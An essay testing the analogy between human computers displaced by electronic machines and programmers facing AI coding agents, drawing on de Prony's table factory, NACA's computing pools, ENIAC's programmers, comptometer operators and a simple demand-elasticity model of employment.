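# Computers Replaced Hand Calculation; Will AI Replace Programming? How Well the Historical Comparison Holds

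## What the comparison claims

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for an observatory, a survey party or a book of navigational tables, at first with pencil and paper and later with a desk calculating machine. The earliest use mentioned in Myhrvold's *The Myth of The Innovation Menace* (2018) is from 1613. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of technology writing for *Communications of the ACM*, found the human sense still present in English dictionaries of the 1990s and 2000s. Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* recounts that computing was one of the few careers open to college-educated women in the early twentieth century, alongside teaching and nursing. Women worked as computers at employers from AT&T to NASA.

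Human computers were people who carried out calculations that somebody else had planned. Electronic machines took over both the work and the name "computer". Now that AI systems write working programs, many people use this history to forecast what will happen to programmers and to the skill of writing code by hand, without having AI generate it. From the same few decades, some writers conclude that programming is finished as a job, and others conclude that the world will soon employ more programmers than ever.

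An AI coding assistant uses a language model to suggest or explain code while a person writes it. A coding agent works over many steps with little human input. The developer Simon Willison (2026) defines agents as systems in which a language model writes code that other tools then run and test in a loop. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. Its author, who had programmed for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand at about that time. In September 2026 Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, described how the company's model Claude writes production code, supported by automated tests, reviews and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model that same month, lists installing and testing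 software autonomously among its uses. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, times how long software tasks take people and tracks the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to emptysqua.re's research review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, that length has doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. By late 2026 agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

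### Four predictions from one history

The bluntest prediction is that programming will disappear as an occupation. A Learning Day's *Human computers* (2026) starts from a remark by Aditya Agarwal, a former chief technology officer of Dropbox, that it no longer makes sense for humans to write code. The post then recalls *Hidden Figures*, the 2016 film about Katherine Johnson and the other Black women who calculated for NASA's early space missions, and adds, "Computers completely replaced them." Its own prediction is narrower than the loss of an occupation. It expects many of the "tasks within knowledge work" to go the same way, but it still expects there to be software engineers in 2028, doing very different things.

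People also conclude from the film that the workers move up. In April 2026 the mathematician gkorpal wrote in *Back to the future* that the best way for most human computers to survive the IBM mainframe was to learn Fortran, an early programming language, and that programmers must now "pivot" toward high-level problem-solving. The evidence is thin, consisting of the film and a table of earlier pivots that gkorpal asked Google's Gemini to draw up, in which linotype operators become designers of digital layouts and telegraphers become network engineers. Such pairs show that a new job resembles an old one, but not that any telegrapher became a network engineer.

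People in the field make firmer versions of the comparison. In a remark that Willison posted in July 2026, D. Richard Hipp, who created the SQLite database, recalls that firms once paid COBOL programmers to write every query of a large data set. SQL then let people get the same result from a short specification, and programmers stayed on in a slightly altered job. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) likens the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises the machine that does the heavy lifting and is responsible for the load.

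The optimists' favourite version of the comparison predicts that total employment will grow, because people buy so much more of a product when it gets cheaper. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, gave the best-known historical version in 2018, in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. He argued that digital computers did not make mathematicians obsolete because machines mastered arithmetic, which is one kind of mathematics among many, and each gain in computing power opened a further class of problems that needed people to program them. NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber the human computers it employed in the 1960s, so he concludes that human jobs "multiplied".

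Myhrvold gives no headcounts, but the larger problem is that he compares different occupations. Today's computational physicists do not hold the job that the women of the 1960s held, which no longer exists. Mathematicians are also a poor test, since nobody had hired them to add up columns. Myhrvold himself grants that spreadsheets eliminated the most repetitive mathematical work. He describes a field that grew while one occupation within it disappeared, and a programmer in 2026 would want to know whether programming is more like the field or the occupation.

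Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of programming books, avoids this difficulty by comparing programmers with earlier programmers. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* goes through machine code, assembly language, compiled languages, Windows and the web. Each relieved programmers of something they had needed to know, and each time, O'Reilly argues, cheaper software found more buyers, leaving "more programmers, not fewer". Other precedents suggest the opposite. Fortune (2026) notes that cash machines did not increase the employment of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software sharply reduced bookkeeping even as accounting grew.

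The fourth prediction, about the skill rather than the job, is that writing code by hand will lose its market value, as calculating by hand did, but keep some use as training. Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, develops this idea in CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers*. He compares coding by hand to operating a comptometer, a mechanical adding machine on which an operator could enter 233 by pressing three keys at once. A skilled operator could total a list of expenses faster than people can today. Comptometer schools graduated more than 20,000 operators a year in the 1920s, but the skill is now lost.

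Baquero does not want people to give up programming by hand as they gave up hand calculation. He compares coding by hand to taking the stairs, which is slower but keeps a person fit, and delegating to AI to taking the lift. AI-generated code often differs slightly from what the task required, and a person who never learned to program may be unable to notice. The case for practising by hand therefore assumes that somebody will still have to check the code and that people learn to check code by writing it. Automated review of the kind Cherny describes could reduce the need for human checking.

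All four predictions can come true in a single case. Within the same twenty years, an occupation may end, some of its members may find better work, the surrounding field may grow and the old skill may lose its market value. Evidence for one prediction is therefore weak evidence for another, and much of the disagreement about the human computers comes from writers defending different predictions.

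### Tasks, occupations and the price of a skill

A task is one piece of work, such as adding a column of figures or writing a function. An occupation is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) traces economists' interest in the distinction to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane, which shifted the study of automation from occupations to tasks. The choice of unit affects estimates of how many jobs are at risk. A 2013 Oxford study that Myhrvold attacks put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk from computers. Estimates built up from tasks, such as Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's in 2016, often find less risk, because a job with some automatable tasks usually has others that can't be automated.

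Programming is a mixed bundle of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding, depending on the study. The rest, in their account, is deciding what to build, testing the result and being accountable for it. METR's measurements have a similar limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a code base. A "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Some AI executives have moved toward the same distinction. According to Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now expects AI to replace large parts of existing jobs but not the jobs themselves.

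Occupations also change their names, so it can be hard to tell whether one has disappeared. *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, by the economist Brad DeLong, gives rough American figures of 500,000 computer programmers in 1995, and 250,000 computer programmers and 2.25 million software developers by 2025. The occupation halved if only computer programmers are counted, but grew fivefold if software developers are included.

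Skill devaluation is a fall in what the labour market pays for a skill, and it can happen while employment rises. The economist James Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, recalls that machines removed most of the labour from making cloth in the nineteenth century while employment in textiles kept growing for decades. Yet wages stayed flat or depressed for most of the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, as O'Reilly reports from Bessen's research on the mills of Lowell, Massachusetts. The effect on pay and employment depends largely on whether the machine takes the tasks that need the most training or the ones that most workers could do, as the history of bookkeepers and inventory clerks after 1980 illustrates.

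### The arithmetic of cheaper output

The prediction that employment will grow has a simple formula underneath it. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work in an occupation at negligible cost. Each unit of output now needs only 1 − *s* as much labour as before, so output per worker rises by the factor

g = 1/(1 − s).

If the price falls in the same proportion, it drops to 1/*g* of its old level. How much more people then buy depends on the demand elasticity *e*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* stays constant, purchases grow by the factor g^e. Dividing the extra output by the extra output per worker gives the change in employment:

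g^e / g = g^(e − 1).

If 100 developers write 100 programs a year and AI then does 60 per cent of the work, the same developers could write 250 programs, each at 40 per cent of the original cost. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers would want about 395 programs, which would take 158 developers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they would want only 158 programs, which would take 63 developers. The table gives employment afterwards as a multiple of employment before.

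| Share automated (s) | Output per worker (g) | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More automation increases the number of jobs if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. In O'Reilly's example, programmers become ten times as productive and the opportunities for software grow twentyfold, so the world needs twice as many programmers. This corresponds to *s* = 0.9 and an elasticity of about 1.3.

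In the bottom row, *s* reaches 1 and a program needs no labour, so employment is zero for any finite number of programs, whatever the elasticity. Employment in the right-hand column therefore climbs to ten times its old level and then falls to nothing. The drop is this sudden because the elasticity is treated as a constant. Tenfold employment at *s* = 0.99 requires customers to buy a thousand times as much software, and at some point they will have enough. If O'Reilly's twentyfold is all that anyone will ever want, employment can be no more than 20 × (1 − *s*) of its old level. That is double the old level at *s* = 0.9, equal to it at 0.95, and a fifth of it at 0.99. With any ceiling on demand, the decline begins well before full automation and can't be foreseen from the years of growth that come first.

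Bessen writes that cloth followed this pattern, with prices falling and sales rising for more than a century until, by the middle of the twentieth century, closets were full and cheaper cloth no longer brought in many more buyers. He names two ways software jobs could fall, the same two as in the formula: demand for new software runs out, or firms can produce software without human labour. He thinks neither is close. In his figures for the United States, output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, while the real output of software grew by about 9.3 per cent a year, so the number of developers kept rising. An elasticity above 1 would make output grow faster than productivity, but so would rising incomes or the arrival of the smartphone, and the figures do not separate these causes from falling prices.

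The value of *s* is no easier to estimate. The share of code that AI writes is a bad guide, because *s* is a share of working time. If AI took over all coding and nothing else, the 2019 review's range would put *s* between 0.09 and 0.61, and output per worker would rise by a factor of between 1.1 and 2.6. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. This implies an *s* of almost 0.9 if output is measured in lines and about 0.23 if it is measured in releases. Neither measure is clean, since releases vary in size, but the gap is wide enough to change the forecast.

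Narayanan and Kapoor expect *s* to stay well short of 1 because they think better models will not remove the obstacles to automating two tasks, deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. They acknowledge that this is partly a claim about society, since norms and liability law can keep a human accountable even if the machine no longer needs one. Anyone who expects customers to accept software that no person has checked will put the limit on *s* much higher.

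### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes that labour is the only cost and that sellers pass the whole saving on. If wages instead make up half the price of a program, and the other half (computing power, offices and marketing) stays the same, automating 60 per cent of the labour cuts the price by 30 per cent rather than 60. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by a factor of 1.7. Since each program needs only 0.4 of the old labour, employment falls to 0.68 of its former level, whereas the formula gives a rise to 1.58. Preventing that fall would require an elasticity of about 2.6.

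More elaborate models also move the dividing line. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts job growth, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, more because of reduced hiring than layoffs. The rise is 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 at 8. This happens because growing firms place AI in new positions, while firms that cannot grow replace existing employees with it. Although the result comes from a simulation rather than labour-market data, it is a reason to distrust any argument that relies only on demand being elastic.

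The other large assumption is that the same people can do the work that remains. The formula counts hours of labour but not who works them. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong* (2026), Stephan Schmidt, a coach to technology executives, makes this point against the optimists. The paradox is the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons's observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Schmidt accepts that cheaper code will lead to far more software, but he doesn't think it will lead to more developers, because he expects restaurant owners, coaches and teachers to build their own tools with AI and never hire anyone. In the formula's terms, output rises, but people outside the occupation work the extra hours.

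Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not replace programmers. Promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL all raised hopes that ordinary people would soon be able to do without programmers. That never happened, because the obstacle was judgment rather than syntax. The record so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it comes from tools that still required users to write a formal language, which coding agents do not.

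The formula also omits the time that retraining takes. In *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, written for the Computer History Museum, Marc Weber (2021) counts human computers among the workers who lost their jobs to machines. He argues that new occupations replace old ones smoothly only while change is slow enough for young people to train for them, and that trouble comes when change makes masses of workers redundant in mid-career.

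## People who calculated for a living

How easily workers can retrain depends on what their old job involved, and the title "computer" covered very different jobs. A human computer in one office might do nothing but add, while in another a woman with a mathematics degree could turn raw photographs of wind-tunnel test results into finished graphs. Both jobs relied on a way of dividing up calculation that dates from the French Revolution.

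### The logarithm factory

In 1793 the French government asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of the national land survey, for new logarithmic and trigonometric tables. The metric reformers had divided the right angle decimally, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless, and the government wanted the new tables to be the grandest ever calculated. De Prony would not have lived to finish them by the usual methods. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an account from 1824, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop at the chapter on how pin-makers divide their labour, and deciding to manufacture logarithms the same way.

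De Prony split his staff into three tiers. Four or five eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight planners, practised at turning formulas into numbers, calculated starting values and wrote them along the top of large sheets with a hundred lines. Seventy or eighty adders filled in the other ninety-nine lines. The adders only needed to add, subtract and write legibly, and each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. He noticed that the least intelligent adders made the fewest mistakes. Two groups did every calculation separately so that the planners could compare the results. By his estimate, the adders produced about 99 per cent of the 2.3 million numbers in the tables, and the rest came from formulas.

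The staff was probably smaller than he remembered. In *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (2011), Denis Roegel concluded from the survey's pay records that it probably never had more than 20 or 25 human computers working on the tables at once. He also thinks that later writers exaggerated the role of the hairdressers who supposedly joined the adders after the Revolution changed hair fashions. There may have been two or three. The work ended around 1796 and filled seventeen large volumes, which were never printed. Some of the human computers then moved to the Bureau des longitudes, a new government office, to calculate astronomical tables.

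### Why addition was enough

The adders could produce logarithms without understanding them because the planners used the method of differences. The English mathematician Charles Babbage explained it with a table of squares in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). The steps from each square to the next are 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on, each 2 more than the last, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1.

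| Number | Square | Step to the next square | Growth of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

Anyone who has the top row can continue the table by adding. Adding the step to the square gives the next square (1 + 3 = 4), and adding 2 to the step gives the next step (3 + 2 = 5). The third row is then 9 (4 + 5) and 7 (5 + 2). Reaching the square of 100 this way takes 197 additions and no multiplication.

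The method works for any polynomial, meaning a sum of multiples of powers, such as n³ + 2n. Menabrea and Lovelace give the general rule in *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*. If the highest power is m, the differences become constant after m rounds of subtraction. Each new entry then takes m additions.

Over a short range, the logarithm function is very close to a polynomial. From 1000 to 1003, the logarithm rises by 0.000434077, then 0.000433644, then 0.000433211, so each step is 0.000000433 smaller than the last. Adding more columns of differences makes the results accurate to more decimals. De Prony's largest table had fourteen decimals and five columns of differences, so each logarithm took five additions. This is consistent with Roegel's account, which gives working speeds of about 1,000 additions or 200 logarithms a day.

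The approximation eventually drifts, so the planners had to calculate fresh starting values from the formula, in this case every 200 numbers. Fresh values also allow a quick check, because an adder's mistake carries into every later line. If the last line agrees with an independently calculated value, the lines above it are almost certainly right.

### Machines and cheaper workers

Work that needs so little judgement is an obvious job for a machine. In an 1822 letter, Babbage proposed an engine to do the adding. He put de Prony's staff at 96 and estimated that the engine would cut it to 12. One or two mathematicians would be enough, since the formulas already existed. The planners would give their starting values to the engine instead of the adders, and a few superintendents would look after it.

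In his 1832 book, Babbage explained why dividing labor saves money. An employer who has one man make a whole pin must pay him all day at the rate for his most skilled task, even while he does work that a child could do. By his figures, this would make pins three and three-quarter times as expensive. Dividing the work lets the employer buy only as much of each grade of skill as he needs. The same reasoning applied to de Prony, whose salary in the winter of 1795–96 was 12,000 francs a year, when a human computer's was 3,750.

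Babbage never got his engines into regular use, and when reliable calculating machines reached scientific offices, they did not reduce the staff at first. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Lorraine Daston follows the change at the British Nautical Almanac, an office that published astronomical tables for sailors. In 1928 Leslie Comrie, who became its superintendent two years later, wanted to rent a punched-card machine to calculate the Moon's positions. The rent, the cards and the wages of the women who would punch them came to £607, compared with £500 a year by the old methods.

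The new methods were eventually at least 20 per cent cheaper, partly because the office changed who did the work. It had been sending calculations to retired staff, clergymen and teachers, who worked at home with logarithm tables. Comrie gave the work to young unmarried women, who operated the machines in the office for lower pay. The office's demand for experts in logarithms was therefore falling more than a decade before the first electronic computers.

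Planning, meanwhile, took more time. One man had calculated the Moon's transits in four or five months. With machines, six or seven people shared the job and followed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Comrie told the Admiralty that preparation for the machines and their operators made up 20 or 30 per cent of the work. He thought two brothers on the old staff were too set in their habits to use machines, though he trusted them to proofread tables.

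### The Mathematical Tables Project

In 1938 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a New Deal agency that created jobs for unemployed Americans, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. Desk calculators were common by then, but NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project* explains that most of the staff worked with pencil and paper because the WPA wanted to employ as many people as possible. By 1940 the project had 450 staff, which made it the largest computing organisation in the world, according to NIST, the American standards agency. Its size therefore reflects unemployment more than demand for tables.

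Gertrude Blanch planned the calculations. She had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell but had been working as a bookkeeper for a hat shop. She and a staff of twelve mathematicians collected methods from journals in a dozen fields and turned them into worksheets that people with little mathematical training could follow. David Alan Grier, a historian of human computing, tells her story in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, published by the Mathematical Association of America.

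Most of the workers only added, according to NIST's *Prehistory*. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. Because the workers did not understand negative numbers, Blanch's planning committee gave them black and red pencils. According to a sign on the wall, two black numbers made a black one and two red numbers made a red one. Anyone who had to combine a black number with a red one handed the sheet to another group.

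Blanch found that doing every calculation two or three times would not catch all the errors, because people who use the same method tend to make the same mistakes. She therefore had the workers run the method of differences backwards. They took the differences between successive entries in a finished table, then the differences of those, until the results should have been constant. Any mistake appeared as a jump. For example, if a table of the squares from 1 to 49 had 26 instead of 25, the second differences would be 2, 2, 3, 0, 3 instead of all 2s. Users found few errors, if any, in the published volumes.

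The project began to shrink before electronic computers could have been the cause. The Works Progress Administration stopped paying for it in early 1943, three years before ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, appeared in public. Some of the staff went to the Navy's Hydrographic Office and others to the wartime Office for Scientific Research. Those who remained took on war work, including ballistics tables and calculations for the Manhattan Project, though they were not told what those calculations were for. The Navy kept funding the project after the war, as automatic computers were starting to overtake hand calculation. It closed in 1946 or 1947 (NIST gives both years).

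### Langley and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The human computers at Langley, a research laboratory in Virginia, had a broader job. Langley belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) dates the work from 1935, when Virginia Tucker, a former high-school teacher with a mathematics degree, joined four other women in the laboratory's first computer pool. By 1946 Tucker headed a department that had trained about 400 women.

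Langley's engineers did their own calculations until 1935. Langley changed this for the reason Babbage gave for dividing up pin-making. Smithsonian magazine's *“Hidden Figures” and Human Computers* discusses a 1942 memorandum in which R. H. Cramer, of the aircraft maker Curtiss, explained how his company could copy the system. The engineers admitted to him that the women calculated faster and more accurately than they did, and felt that "mere repetitive calculations" wasted their training.

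The engineers tested a wing or propeller in a wind tunnel, changed one feature slightly and tested it again, so there was always more data. During a test, tubes of liquid on a board showed the air pressure at different points on the model, and a camera photographed the tubes. The women read the liquid levels from the film, often with a magnifying glass, and wrote them on worksheets. They did the calculations with slide rules and electric desk calculators, plotted the results on graph paper and checked them. They then returned everything to the engineers, who used it to design the next test.

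This took more judgement than filling in de Prony's sheets, because the women at Langley did some of the planning as well as the arithmetic. They smoothed and interpreted data, organised the calculations themselves and devised new methods for aeronautical problems. Helen Willey edited a handbook on processing data from one of the wind tunnels, and several of her colleagues co-wrote research reports with engineers.

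Their pay did not reflect this. The civil service classed them as "subprofessionals", and in the 1940s a junior computer earned $1,440 a year. Men with similar qualifications often joined as junior engineers, a professional grade that started at $2,600, about 80 per cent more. The job still paid much better than most other work available to women. Rowena Becker, for example, earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she came to Langley in 1942. Because the salaries depended on the other jobs open to women as well as on the value of calculation, they are poor evidence of how far electronic computers devalued the skill.

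Black women, whom Langley began recruiting in the 1940s, had even fewer opportunities. They started in a segregated section, the West Area Computers. One woman had accepted a job in the chemistry division, but Langley moved her to the West Computers because the division did not employ African Americans.

In 1947 NACA acquired a Bell electronic computer, a huge machine that read its data from punched tape. A group of human computers under Sara Bullock programmed it to solve equations for flight near the speed of sound. Yet Langley kept hiring human computers for another twenty years. Christine Darden, who had studied programming at college, joined as one in 1967. After five years of computing and programming without promotion, she transferred to research on sonic booms, and eventually earned a doctorate and became an engineer. Human computing continued at Langley into the 1970s, overlapping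 with electronic computing for more than two decades, which fits Weber's view that the change was gradual.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California also kept both kinds of computer for years. JPL's *When Computers Were Human* describes women who calculated a spacecraft's planned path, then worked out its actual position from the signals it sent back and compared the two. In the late 1950s they worked alongside an IBM 704, which was fast at some calculations but much less reliable than they were. Some of these women became NASA's earliest programmers. Sue Finley, who started as a human computer in 1958, became an engineer and was still at the laboratory more than 50 years later. Janez Lawson, a human computer in 1953, already had a degree in chemical engineering and went on to a career in that field.

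### Six women and ENIAC

The clearest direct move from calculating to programming happened at the University of Pennsylvania in 1945. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had a team of women there who calculated artillery firing tables. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* puts their number at 100, and Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* puts it at 80. Most had university degrees, and their work involved solving differential equations.

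The Army paid for ENIAC to replace these women, but somebody had to set the machine up for each problem. Adele and Herman Goldstine, who led the human computing, chose six of their best mathematicians: Kathleen McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff. The six studied ENIAC's blueprints to learn how it worked. They programmed it by setting switches and connecting cables so that its units carried out the steps of a calculation in the right order. They also handled the punched cards and tracked down faults, sometimes crawling inside to replace a vacuum tube.

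ENIAC needed 20 seconds for a trajectory that took a human computer 40 hours, according to *The women they wrote out of the photo* (2026), so it was 7,200 times as fast. No amount of skill at arithmetic could compete with that, but the six human computers who became ENIAC's programmers could still use their knowledge of how to break a trajectory into steps. Their status did not rise, because their superiors saw programming as an extension of human computing and therefore as subprofessional women's work. The press demonstration in February 1946 gave the impression that an engineer only had to press a button.

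The Goldstines picked between 6 and 8 per cent of the team. The share who could have learned to program was surely higher, since there was only one machine to program, and some of the others may have become programmers elsewhere. Moving to programming did not guarantee a lifetime in computing. Jennings, later Jean Bartik, worked on two of ENIAC's successors, BINAC and UNIVAC, and held other technical jobs, but then spent 25 years as an estate agent.

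### What became of the rest

The large computing offices had closed by the mid-1960s, according to an MAA review of Grier's book *When Computers Were Human*. Nobody seems to have counted where their staff went. Counting them would require a full list of employees and a way to trace each person, and for NASA even the list is missing. *The Human Computer Project*, founded by Margot Lee Shetterly, author of *Hidden Figures*, is still recovering the names of the women who worked for NACA and NASA from the 1930s to the 1980s. A Smithsonian museum joined the project as a partner in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine's *New Partnership Illuminates Hidden Record of NASA’s Human Computers* (2025).

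The closest thing to a study of outcomes is a 1994 manuscript in the *Beverly E. Golemba papers*. Golemba interviewed women who had calculated at NACA about their backgrounds, careers and private lives, and the archive's description lists thirteen of them, about 3 per cent of the number Langley had trained by 1946. They are not a random sample, since they include Dorothy Vaughan and Mary Jackson, two of the three heroines of *Hidden Figures*, as well as Willey and Vera Huckel, who worked at the laboratory for decades.

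The biographies show that Langley's women could become programmers or engineers, but not that this was usual. If one in ten of the 400 women did so, that would make forty successful careers, more than enough to fill the books and films, and would leave 360 women unaccounted for. The same books and films could exist if half of the women had made the move.

Langley's staff were also not typical of human computers. Most of the women there had degrees, whereas the MAA's reviewer describes the staff of the large computing offices as mostly high-school graduates in need of work. There is even less evidence about these workers. Grier writes that many of the people who wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a standard reference work, learned their skills on the job at the Mathematical Tables Project and in its lunch-hour seminars, but he doesn't say how many.

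At least a list of names exists for an earlier group. Smithsonian Magazine reports that 216 women worked on the photographic plates at the observatory where Annie Jump Cannon and Henrietta Leavitt made their discoveries. Cannon and Leavitt had distinguished careers in astronomy, but most of the others never rose above the rank of computer. Promotion out of calculating was therefore already the exception long before electronic machines.

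Even a full count would be hard to interpret. Many women joined Langley during the war and expected to stay only until it ended. A woman who left in 1946 to raise a family would look the same in a list of departures as one who left in 1960 because a machine did her work. To tell them apart, a historian would have to compare departures before and after each office acquired its machines and check whether the office stopped hiring.

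### The adders and the planners

Electronic computers replaced one of de Prony's three tiers, the adders. They automated close to 100 per cent of the job for a worker at the Mathematical Tables Project who did nothing but add. The share was smaller at Langley, where the machines took over the calculations but somebody still had to prepare the data, decide how to process it and judge the results. This may be why so many of the known success stories come from Langley, although the women's degrees explain it equally well.

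The planners' work became programming. In an interview for Washington Technology's *Survival Guide*, Grier says that people in human computing called this work "planning" until the 1950s, when the word "programming" replaced it. He says the mathematician John von Neumann visited a British wartime computing group run by John Todd. On the train back to London, the two men sketched out a problem and saw that solving it took only a strict set of instructions and no judgement. Daston argues that historians have paid too much attention to the adders, whom Babbage wanted to replace, and too little to the planners, who broke formulas down into steps and so created the algorithms that machines later carried out.

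There were always far fewer planners than adders. By de Prony's own figures, he had about ten adders for each planner, and the Mathematical Tables Project had 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians, or about 37 to one. If a machine had done all the adding and former adders had filled every planning job, most of them would still have been out of work unless the number of calculations worth planning had grown at least tenfold. It grew far more than that, but over decades. The new jobs also went to people who already had skills like those of the six women at ENIAC, which were very different from adding black numbers to black numbers.

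Programmers who expect to share the fate of the human computers are therefore usually comparing themselves to the adders, but their work descends from that of the planners, which became more valuable once machines did the adding. Coding agents now do much of that planning, turning a description of a problem into exact steps, so the growth of programming after 1946 does not guarantee that it will grow again. A closer precedent comes from programming itself. In the 1940s and 1950s, the planners split into people who planned calculations and coders who translated the finished plans into machine instructions. Compilers then began to take over the translation.

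## Office clerks and the first business computers

Most people who added for a living in the twentieth century worked in offices. Insurance companies, railways and shops totaled premiums, fares and invoices every day. By 1950, about one in eight American workers was a clerk. Offices had used calculating machines for decades before the first computers arrived, and operating one of them, the comptometer, had become a skilled job.

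### The comptometer operators

Dorr E. Felt, a young mechanic in Chicago, built the first successful comptometer in 1885. Its keyboard had a column of keys, numbered 1 to 9, for each decimal place. Pressing a key immediately added its value to the total. Pressing 3 in the tens column, for example, raised the total by 30, and the mechanism carried to the next column on the left when necessary. Most adding machines required the user to enter a number on the keys and then turn a handle or pull a lever to add it.

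A trained operator was fast because she could press a key in every column at once, adding a whole number in one movement. Other operations took knowledge as well as speed. To multiply 233 by 12, she pressed the keys for 233 twice, then moved her hand one column to the left and pressed the same keys once, adding 466 and 2,330 to make 2,796. To subtract 233 from 500, she added 767 (1,000 minus 233) and ignored the 1 carried into the thousands, leaving 267. Some makers left out the keys above 5 because striking the 4 twice was less tiring than reaching for the 8.

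Schools for operators opened in the United States in 1905. Estimates of how many people they trained each year in the 1920s range from 10,000 to Baquero's figure of more than 20,000. The first operators were men, but the work later became a common job for young women. The job disappeared in the 1970s, when cheap electronic calculators, computers and the people who typed data into them took over the work. Anyone could multiply on an electronic calculator by pressing one extra key, so the chords and shifts no longer saved time.

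*Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) converts census counts to a single set of job definitions. By its figures, there were 19,000 calculating-machine operators of all kinds in 1950, 39,000 in 1960, 37,000 in 1970 and 18,000 in 1980. The occupation doubled in the decade when large firms bought their first computers. The schools of the 1920s trained at least as many people in two years as the census found in 1950, so many of their graduates probably worked under other titles, such as bookkeeper or payroll clerk. Those workers could keep their jobs when offices stopped using comptometers, though they no longer used the skill they had trained for.

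### What happened in twenty offices

The best early evidence on computers and clerks comes from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) study, Weinberg's *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Bulletin 1276, 1960). It covers 20 offices of large private companies, each of which had used a large computer for business data for at least a year by mid-1957. The computers cost more than $1 million to buy or $25,000 a month to rent, and the 20 offices represented more than half of the companies then using such systems for clerical work. The offices used them for payrolls, customer bills and insurance premiums. All but one had previously done this work on punched-card machines, so the computer was the latest of several rounds of mechanisation.

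In 18 of the offices, the researchers listed everyone in the units whose work moved to the computer. They compared each person's job six months before the computer arrived with their job a year after it arrived.

| A year after installation | All ages | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees traced | 2,808 | 2,164 | 644 |
| Same position | 53% | 49% | 68% |
| New position in the same unit | 20% | 21% | 14% |
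| Moved to another unit | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| No longer working there | 15% | 18% | 7% |

Of the 427 people who were no longer working there, 328 had resigned, 42 had retired or died and 35 had taken leave. The companies discharged 13 and laid off only nine. Among those who stayed, 740 (31 per cent) were in a higher grade than before and 33 were in a lower one. Most of those 33 kept their old pay.

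Even so, the affected units lost about a quarter of their jobs. In all, 758 people (27 per cent of the original staff) left the company or moved to another unit, so the units can have replaced very few of them. The companies had time to arrange this because, on average, nearly three years passed between the first study of whether to buy a computer and its normal operation. During that time many offices stopped filling vacancies or filled them with temporary staff. One insurer moved men likely to be drafted and young women into units it planned to automate next, because it expected them to leave anyway.

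The computers therefore mainly harmed people whom the offices would otherwise have hired, and those people do not appear in any of Weinberg's tables. Total employment at 17 of the offices rose by 7 per cent between 1953 and 1957, while clerical employment nationwide rose by about 15 per cent. That gap is consistent with reduced hiring, though Weinberg had no similar offices without computers for comparison. Some of the promotions would have happened without the computers.

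Conditions were also unusually favourable. The study covered years of growth, when people who disliked their new duties could find other work, and the affected units held only about 5 per cent of office staff. At one company whose business shrank in 1958, after the study period, some of the affected employees did lose their jobs.

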